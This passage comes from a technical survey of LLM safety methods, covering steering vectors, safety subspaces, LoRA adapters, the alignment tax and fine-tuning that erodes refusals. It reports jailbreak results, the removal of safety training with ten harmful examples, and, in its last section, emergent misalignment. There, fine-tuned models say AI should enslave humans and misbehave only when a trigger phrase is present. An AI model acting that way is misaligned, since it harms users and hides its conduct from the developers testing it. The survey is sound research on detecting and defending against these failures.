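$$\|\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \alpha \|\tilde\Delta P\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the matrix small, to prevent it from fitting accidents of the sample. This is a form of linear regression, and it has an exact solution:

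$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P \left(P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P\right)^{+},$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when some directions are missing. On Llama 3.1 8B the fitting took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for training the model to refuse the same harmful prompts.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has three activations and the sampled harmless prompts give (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Both lie in the plane where the third number is zero, so the only empty direction is (0, 0, 1), and $P$ keeps the third number and deletes the other two. Suppose also that a harmful prompt gives (1, 1, 2) and the refusal vector is (4, 2, 0). Without the second term in the regression, the solution is

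$$\Delta h = h_3 \times (2, 1, 0),$$

where $h_3$ is the third activation.

| Prompt | Activations | Push | Share of the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled harmless prompt | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0% |
| Harmful prompt | (1, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 0) | 100% |
| New harmless prompt, slightly outside the plane | (2, 2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 5% |
| New harmless prompt, further outside | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 50% |

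The refusal vector in this example lies inside the harmless plane. This does no damage, because the constraint applies to the activations that trigger a push and leaves the direction of the push free. The two new prompts show how the protection weakens outside the sample. A bread recipe phrased in an unusual way might get the 5% push, which would probably not change the answer. A worried gardener's question about foxglove poisoning might get the 50% push, and the model might refuse.

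Sheng and colleagues measure this weakness by the share of an activation's squared length that lies inside the harmless space. The two new prompts in the table have shares of 99.9% and 83%. On Llama, real test prompts had average shares between 95.9% and 99.3%, depending on the layer. Because the share is based on squared length, a share of 96% still leaves a component outside the space that is a fifth as long as the whole activation.

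Developers can revise this safety component separately because $P$ depends only on the harmless prompts. They can add new kinds of harmful request and refit $\tilde\Delta$ while keeping the same protection for everything in the harmless space. But if they later forbid a subject that the harmless sample covers, such as lock-picking, no choice of $\tilde\Delta$ can push those activations, and they have to rebuild $P$ from a different sample.

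### How much safety and how much usefulness

With 14,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the harmless activations will normally extend at least slightly in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as if they contained no harmless activity. The method may therefore slightly change the activations of even a sampled harmless prompt. It preserves them only approximately, although its equations describe a change of exactly zero.

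They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with 100 harmful questions and seven kinds of jailbreak attack that did not appear in the training data. The table gives the results for Llama. Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical adjust the refusal vector and then add it to every request, and Circuit Breaker trains a LoRA adapter to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. "Borderline questions" are harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The utility score averages the results on these questions, two maths tests and a test of general instructions.

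| Llama 3.1 8B with | Jailbreaks refused | Borderline questions answered | School maths | Competition maths | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety component | 49% | 92.4% | 81% | 45% | 67.1 |
| Refusal vector on every request | 100% | 4.0% | 65% | 37% | 29.1 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77% | 84.8% | 81% | 43% | 64.0 |
| Surgical | 83% | 62.0% | 80% | 48% | 59.3 |
| Conditional steering | 81% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% | 30.2 |
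| Circuit Breaker | 84% | 84.8% | 48% | 18% | 43.6 |
| *AlphaSteer* | 92% | 91.2% | 84% | 46% | 67.3 |

*AlphaSteer* refused 97% of the jailbreaks on Qwen and 98% on Gemma, while the utility score fell from 77.6 to 75.9 on Qwen and from 63.8 to 62.4 on Gemma. Each maths test had only 100 questions, so a change of one to three points is one to three questions and could be chance. These scores also measure only whether utility is preserved on average, not on every prompt.

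Conditional steering scored zero on maths because its gate classified the problems as harmful and the model refused them. The same method worked well against hallucination in tests by Siu and colleagues, so much of the failure probably comes from how the gate was set up for this comparison. Still, a gate that misclassifies a harmless prompt applies the full vector, whereas *AlphaSteer*'s steering grows gradually as a prompt's activations move out of the harmless space.

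Sheng and colleagues included 900 maths problems in their harmless sample, which could explain the good maths scores. When they removed these problems, the scores on Llama and Gemma hardly changed, and Qwen's school maths score fell from 95% to 91%. The other harmless prompts evidently covered most of the directions that maths problems use.

The size of the sample mattered far more. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and with 1,000 it fell further. A sample of 1,000 can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, which makes many directions that ordinary prompts use look unused. The model with the smallest sample still refused 99.7% of jailbreaks, so a test of safety alone would not have revealed the problem, as with *HyperSafe*.

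The share of directions that developers treat as empty has a similar effect:

| Share of directions treated as empty | Jailbreaks refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4% | 67.3 |
| 60% | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 42.1 |

Almost nothing changes between 30% and 60%, so developers don't have to find a precise setting. The strength $\lambda$ needs more careful tuning. Against one attack that scrambles the text of a request, *AlphaSteer* refused none of the requests at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. These disguised requests may have activations close to the harmless space, where the push is weak.

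An attacker with full access to the model and the steering matrix also did fairly badly against *AlphaSteer*. Under an automated attack adapted to each defence, Llama refused 57.5% of harmful requests with no safety component, 79.5% with a refusal vector applied to every request, and 95.5% with *AlphaSteer*. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or any model above 9 billion weights.

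### Looking for a separate region for safety

*AlphaSteer* needs only some directions that are active for harmful prompts and mostly inactive for harmless ones. A more ambitious hope is that everything a model has learned about safety, and nothing else, lies in one subspace, meaning a limited set of directions. Developers could then protect that subspace while changing everything else.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They began with the most obvious candidate, which is based on how the weights change during alignment training. This training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it to get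 a matrix of changes, then used a standard decomposition to rank the directions in this matrix by how much of the change they account for. The top directions form the candidate subspace.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model in two ways, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 unsafe answers. Each run produced a weight update $\Delta_T$. They kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace and added it back to the aligned weights $W_A$:

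$$W = W_A + P_k \Delta_T,$$

where $P_k$ is the projection onto the top $k$ directions. If the subspace held only safety, the unsafe training should have kept most of its effect after this projection and the maths training should have lost nearly all of it. As a control, they projected onto the same number of directions picked at random.

The table gives the results for a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness is a language model's rating of answers to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

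| Model | Maths: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Full update | Harmfulness: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
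| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |

The top directions made the unsafe training more effective than random directions did, but on four of the five models they also helped the maths training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions, useful or harmful, has a large effect on behaviour.

The claim that the directions amplify harmfulness and maths performance "equally" is slightly overstated. On Llama 2 7B, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, against 10% for a random quarter. For maths the figures were 40% and 30%, so the choice of directions made less difference. Harmfulness was also more sensitive than maths to this choice on the three Qwen models. The gaps are small and would not help a developer much, because a subspace that carries 40% of a model's improvement in maths is not reserved for safety.

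In a second experiment, closer to a practical defence, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and unsafe answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update by deleting its components along the top alignment directions. On Qwen2.5 3B, the full update raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Deleting the top half of the directions reduced these to 65% and 1.69, while deleting a random half reduced them to 64% and 1.62, so targeting the supposed safety directions gave no advantage.

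Perhaps the candidate was simply the wrong subspace. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight updates. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the main directions of two updates, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two lines at an angle of 60 degrees, for example, have an overlap of 0.25. Alignment training and unsafe fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so any safety subspace should appear in the overlap between them. This overlap was not the largest in any layer of any model, and the maths and unsafe updates usually overlapped more. Some of that similarity may arise because both updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings.

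### Overlapping regions that a classifier can still separate

Ponkshe and colleagues then repeated the comparison with activations, using 5,000 maths problems and two collections of harmful prompts. The two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, although they should have if harmful prompts had their own region.

This result is compatible with the success of the linear probes that Krishna and colleagues tested, because two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts have activations scattered around (0, 1) and harmful ones around (0, −1). Both groups spread over the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second number separates nearly all of them. When Ponkshe and colleagues write that safety is "not linearly separable", they mean that it has no subspace of its own. Their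 experiments don't show that a linear classifier would fail.

*AlphaSteer* requires somewhat more than a classifier does, because it depends on harmful prompts having components in directions that harmless prompts rarely use. This requirement is also compatible with the overlap results. The overlap measure gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whereas *AlphaSteer* works in the 60% of directions where harmless activations extend least. A small difference in those directions can be enough for the regression to use.

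### Removing the harmful part of one vector

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. In the earlier work by Li and colleagues, removing a steering vector's overlap with a known refusal direction repaired only a small part of the damage to safety. Li and Kasneci therefore used an optimiser to find the direction to remove, rather than assuming they knew it. They call the method CAST, for "constrained ablation for safe steering". It is unrelated to conditional steering, which has the same abbreviation.

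CAST takes a finished steering vector $v$ and removes its component along a learned direction $\hat r$ of length 1:

$$\tilde v = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r, \qquad v^* = \tilde v\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|\tilde v\|}.$$

The second formula restores the original length. For example, if $v$ = (3, 4) and $\hat r$ = (0, 1), then $\tilde v$ = (3, 0) and $v^*$ = (5, 0).

The optimiser looks for the direction that solves

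$$\min_{\hat r}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f.$$

$L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much less likely the steered model is than the base model to refuse harmful requests. $L_{\text{effect}}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs produced with the cleaned vector and those produced with the original, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests.

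Optimising $\hat r$ requires a measure that shows whether a tiny change in it helps, and judging whether a whole answer is a refusal is too coarse for that. Li and Kasneci therefore use the probabilities of a short list of tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". If the base model gives such a token the probability $p$ and the steered model gives it $q$, the token contributes $p \ln(p/q)$ to the safety loss. If the base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8, the contribution is 0.55 when steering lowers that probability to 0.4 and −0.09 when steering raises it to 0.9. The loss therefore continues to fall as steering makes refusals of harmful requests more likely than they were in the base model.

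To enforce the two limits, the optimiser minimises

$$L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e (L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f (L_{\text{refusal}} - \varepsilon_f)$$

and adjusts the weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ as it goes. Whenever a limit is broken, its weight rises and the optimiser has to pay more attention to it. Once the limit holds again, the weight falls and safety gets priority. Li and Kasneci set $\varepsilon_f$ to zero, which allows no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The problem has no guarantee of a best solution, but in their experiments the limits held approximately. Cleaning one vector for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

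The tests covered vectors for three traits: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, first averaged over the three traits and seven attack settings, then for the worst combination. Three of the attacks did not appear in training.

| | Qwen2.5 7B: mean | Worst | Qwen2.5 14B: mean | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B: mean | Worst |
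|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

CAST made both Qwen models safer on average than they had been without steering and brought Llama within one percentage point of its starting level. The cleaned vectors also kept most of their intended effect, averaging 105% of the original on the smaller Qwen model, 88% on the larger one and 113% on Llama. Restoring a vector's length after the removal strengthens what remains, which probably helps explain the figures above 100%. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the cleaned vectors raised the refusal rate by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model's.

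### The limits of the repair

Averaged over the three traits, no attack succeeded more than 5 points above the unsteered level, even when Li and Kasneci increased the steering strength by half. But at that strength, the cleaned corrigibility vector on Llama still raised the success of one attack by 12.5 points. That is much less than the 47.2 points for the original vector, but a developer who relied on the average would underestimate the remaining risk.

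The limits on the optimiser turned out to be essential. For the corrigibility vector on Llama at normal strength, Li and Kasneci removed them one at a time:

| Version | Change in attack success (points) | Change in trait score (0–10 scale) | Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| CAST | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Without the limit on refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
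| Without the limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the optimiser found a direction whose removal made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. The part of the vector that damages safety therefore lies close to parts that a developer needs, and geometry alone would not have separated them. Removing more directions did not help either. For the power-seeking vector on the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one reduced attack success by another 1.9 points but eliminated more than half of the intended effect.

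CAST also repairs only the side effect it optimises for, so a vector that no longer weakens refusals may still have most of its other side effects. All three original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy in school maths by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the cleaned vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

### Why both findings can be right

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate place for safety, while Li and Kasneci could separate a vector's damage to safety from its intended effects. A toy model shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose a small push $(a, b)$ changes an intended trait by $a + b$ and the tendency to refuse harmful requests by $a - 2b$. Both numbers affect both behaviours, so a developer could not set either one aside as the number for safety. The pushes (3, 3) and (4, 2) both raise the trait by 6, but the first lowers refusal by 3 and the second leaves it unchanged.

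Repairing one push in this way requires only that the two behaviours respond to the directions in different proportions, which is likely in a space with thousands of dimensions. The condition for a safety subspace is far stricter, because the same directions would have to account for all of a model's safe behaviour, on every kind of prompt, and have no other function. Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that steering can find directions that strongly influence refusal in a particular model, but deny that such directions form a stable region that holds only safety.

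The directions that Li and Kasneci removed support this reading. The cosine similarity between the directions for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, whereas the optimiser should have found much the same direction for every vector if safety had a single direction of its own. Li and Kasneci also averaged the three directions from one Qwen model and removed the result from a fourth vector, for flattery. This reduced the flattery vector's increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. When they ran CAST on the flattery vector itself, attack success fell to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

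The toy model also suggests why stronger steering left more damage. Its simple sums hold only for small pushes, which is why Li and Kasneci trained at half the normal strength or less. A larger push can make a unit such as $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ start to respond, and a correction that worked for small pushes may no longer cancel the effect.

A team that uses CAST therefore has to clean each vector separately and test it at the planned strength. Protecting safety while fine-tuning a model is harder. Some developers project LoRA updates using a fixed safety subspace, but this approach depends on the stricter condition, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no evidence that it holds.

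## Safety trained into shared weights

Developers also train safe behaviour into the base model's weights, usually before they attach any separate component. They can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes Gemini's safety properties mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

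Both methods turn a weight matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$ and leave no boundary between the safety training and everything else. A developer who keeps a copy of $W$ can restore it, but loses whatever the model learned afterwards. If a team trains a model on refusals in March and on tax law in April, it can't cleanly remove the March training, because the April training started from the resulting weights.

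### What a LoRA adapter changes

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the change in a separate file. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 64, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 1 together contain 8,192.

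Deleting $B$ and $A$ restores the base model exactly. Some developers add their product into $W$ to make the model run faster. They then need the original file to recover the base model exactly, since subtracting the product can leave rounding errors.

While the adapter is on, however, it acts on nearly everything. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} B(Ax).$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. If the columns of $B$ are linearly independent, as they normally are after training, the change is zero only when $x$ is in the null space of $A$ ($Ax = 0$).

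Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the second output sets how readily the model refuses. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\alpha}{r} = 1.$$

| Request | Input | Output without adapter | $Ax$ | Output with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in the training data | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | 2 | (6, 3) |
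| Bread recipe | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) |
| Gardener's question about foxgloves | (2, 1.5) | (4, 1.5) | 0.5 | (4, 2) |
| Harmful request of another kind | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | −2 | (2, 1) |

The adapter doesn't affect the recipe request because its two numbers are equal. The model is a little more likely to refuse the gardener. The last request lies on the other side of the null space, so the adapter pushes it away from refusal, and the model may now answer a request that the base model would have refused.

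A LoRA adapter leaves an activation's output unchanged only if the activation satisfies $Ax = 0$ exactly. Almost no activations do so by chance, even with a rank-1 adapter in a real layer with 4,096 inputs, where the null space has 4,095 dimensions. *AlphaSteer* chooses its matrix so that harmless activations fall in or near the null space. Ordinary LoRA training has no such requirement, and it usually puts adapters in dozens of layers. Without a gate, then, a LoRA adapter at best preserves the model's behavior approximately or on average, which fits the 10% loss of conversation quality that Krishna and colleagues measured on Zephyr.

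### The cost to reasoning

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the alignment tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. The survey credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

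The largest reported losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The training made five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried refusals preceded by a short, fixed piece of reasoning (DirectRefusal) and refusals with a long chain of thought (SafeChain). AIME tests competition mathematics, GPQA tests specialist science, and MATH500 tests general mathematics.

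| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it, so the model did worse on all three tests than the original Qwen. None of the 1,000 examples was about mathematics. One likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that the examples all had the same brief reasoning, and the model may have learned to think briefly about everything.

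SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points instead of 31, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful requests. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model, it lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the smaller one would have written. Harmful answers also fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

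### Low-rank updates and corrected gradients

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning disturbs reasoning because it changes the weights in far more directions than refusals require. They measured this with the stable rank, which compares the total size of a matrix with its size along its strongest direction:

$$\text{stable rank}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

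Stable rank measures roughly how many directions a matrix acts along, so a matrix that acts equally along ten directions has a stable rank of 10. Training a 14-billion-weight model on DirectRefusal produced weight changes with a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

They then trained LoRA adapters of rank 1 on the same refusals, for three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and left scores in mathematics, science and programming close to those of the original models. Some scores fell slightly, for example in programming on the 14B model, and some rose slightly on the 7B model. Higher ranks were no better. Adapters on 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers did almost as well as adapters on all of them, but only if the 16 were in the middle.

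*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) makes a similar case. It compares LoRA adapters trained only on safety data with full fine-tuning on safety data alone or mixed with general data, and describes the adapters as "plug-and-play". The term fits how developers install and remove them, but an installed adapter still changes the answers to harmless requests.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when low rank should help. They analyse a model that consists of a single matrix, has already learned a base task perfectly, and then learns a second task. Let $C$ be the error of a model that always outputs zero. Full fine-tuning learns the second task perfectly but ends with an error of at least $C$ on the base task, as if it had forgotten everything. For LoRA, let $\Delta$ be the number by which the chosen rank exceeds the rank that the second task needs. Then, apart from a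 term that becomes negligible,

$$\text{error on the base task} \le C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\text{stable rank of the base task}}.$$

If the rank is one too high and the base task has a stable rank of 118.5, the error is at most 0.8% of $C$. If the stable rank is 1.2, the limit rises to 83% of $C$, which is hardly any protection. In theory, LoRA is therefore better suited to adding a simple skill to a model whose existing skill is complex, as may be the case when a reasoning model learns to refuse.

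The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation for safety in real models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's supporting experiment is also ambiguous. LoRA gave no good compromise between safety and usefulness on Qwen2 1.5B, an ordinary instruction-following model, and they attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning. But that model is also less than a quarter of the size of the smallest one on which LoRA worked, so its size could be the reason. They also did not test jailbreaks, so "as safe as full fine-tuning" applies only to plainly worded harmful requests.

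A different repair corrects each training step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in the model's average reasoning score, counting any improvement as zero. Their reinforcement learning trains safety and reasoning together. At each step it computes two directions in which to move the weights, $g_s$ to improve safety and $g_r$ to improve reasoning. For a small step, the safety part harms reasoning only if the two directions conflict, meaning that $g_s \cdot g_r$ is negative. In that case the method removes the conflicting part:

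$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

With $g_s$ = (3, −1) and $g_r$ = (−1, 1), their dot product is −4 and the corrected direction is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to $g_r$. The corrected direction is less than half as long as $g_s$, so most of the safety signal is lost. To avoid such losses, Sun and colleagues compute $g_r$ from the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety.

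They tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights and report better safety and fewer refusals of harmless requests, with no loss of general reasoning. They say the correction "effectively" eliminates the tax, but this is guaranteed only for small steps and for the problems that went into $g_r$. The selection leaves out the problems that conflict most with safety, even though these most need protection. The correction also doesn't protect abilities missing from the reasoning data, such as translation.

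These results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. Full fine-tuning on one set of refusals halved one model's reasoning accuracy, while LoRA training on the same set reduced other models' accuracy very little. But the evidence for the methods with smaller losses consists of benchmark averages, so it supports only the claim that performance is preserved on average.

### Harmless training that weakens safety

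Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent.

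Reasoning training has since proved more damaging to safety. Huang and colleagues found that it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 16.7% to 60.4% with one set of reasoning data, and to 50.7% and 29.5% with two others. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman, filtering such data would not help, because developers select it carefully and it is unlikely to contain anything unsafe. Methods that limit how far the weights can move also work poorly, because learning to reason requires large changes. Developers usually repeat the safety training afterwards, which brings back the alignment tax.

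Refusal training may be easy to undo because teaching a model to work through any problem also teaches it to work through harmful ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, s1.1 treats a user's request as a puzzle, reasoning for hundreds of words about which Spanish swear word the user has in mind and then supplying it.

However, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found that the effect of harmless data was inconsistent across datasets and training settings. They therefore tested their repair on a mixture of 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Their results do not cover the purely harmless data that Qi and colleagues used.

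### Repairing an adapter after training

CSULoRA ("closest safe update low-rank adaptation") modifies a finished LoRA adapter without further training. It starts from the same matrix $V$ that Ponkshe and colleagues used, which contains the weight changes from alignment training. The main directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared size, define "aligned" sets of inputs and outputs. The method then splits the adapter's update into four blocks, based on whether each block reads from aligned inputs and whether it writes to aligned outputs.

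The block that does both stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by a factor

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $E_b$ is the squared size of the block, and $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. Large blocks outside the aligned directions therefore shrink most.

Suppose the first input and first output of a two-by-two layer are the aligned ones. The four numbers of the update are then the four blocks:

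$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.84 \\ 0.84 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared sizes are 4, 1, 1 and 16, so $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 4 + 0.05 × 22 = 5.1. The corner value of 4 shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and the two values of 1 each shrink by about a sixth. The last step rewrites the corrected update as matrices $B$ and $A$ of the original rank, so the developer can use it like any other adapter.

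Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with several other methods on two small models. SafeLoRA replaces selected parts of the adapter with their projection onto the aligned directions, and RESTA adds a "safety vector" to the weights.

| Model | Version | Following instructions | General knowledge | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 73.6% | 72.0% | 2.7% |
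| | Ordinary LoRA | 83.0% | 73.4% | 60.6% |
| | SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 73.4% | 62.1% |
| | RESTA | 66.5% | 71.2% | 5.2% |
| | CSULoRA | 79.2% | 73.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Before training | 76.5% | 77.1% | 2.5% |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 84.4% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| | SafeLoRA | 85.1% | 77.1% | 4.0% |
| | RESTA | 63.6% | 68.3% | 6.5% |
| | CSULoRA | 85.8% | 77.3% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than they were before the training. It kept all of the improvement in following instructions on Gemma and about 60% on Llama. The last column comes from an automatic search for typical refusal phrases, which counts any answer without one as harmful, even if the answer is useless to an attacker.

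It is less clear why the method works. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment training affect mathematics as well as harmfulness, so it is doubtful that these directions isolate safety. The correction may work partly by weakening the adapter. A developer could check this by shrinking the whole adapter by the same amount, or by replacing the alignment directions with random ones, but the main comparison includes neither test. Another reason for caution is that SafeLoRA, which relies on the same kind of directions, almost solved the problem on Gemma but did nothing for Llama.

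### Narrow training with broad effects

Qi and colleagues studied whether models would still refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans or by recommending dangerous actions to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

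In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The code in those answers was still insecure, so the harm came from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions, not from the code itself. The misaligned models also differed from jailbroken ones, since they still refused many harmful requests. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its broader misconduct also appeared only with the phrase, so a developer who tested the model without it would have found nothing wrong.

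Later work attributes the effect to a general character that training can strengthen or weaken. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared activations before and after such training and found a pattern that strongly controlled the misconduct, which it named the "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect by training on bad medical advice and found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough. In follow-up work, the same group had to penalise changes in a model's answers on other subjects to keep its bad advice confined to medicine, because the broad change was easier to learn.

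The rank-1 result is a warning about low-rank safety training, because changing a layer in one direction can be enough to change a model's conduct on every subject while its mathematics scores stay the same. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-1 adapters because such a small change should leave reasoning intact. But an adapter's rank is the number of directions in which it changes a layer, not the number of behaviours that depend on those directions.

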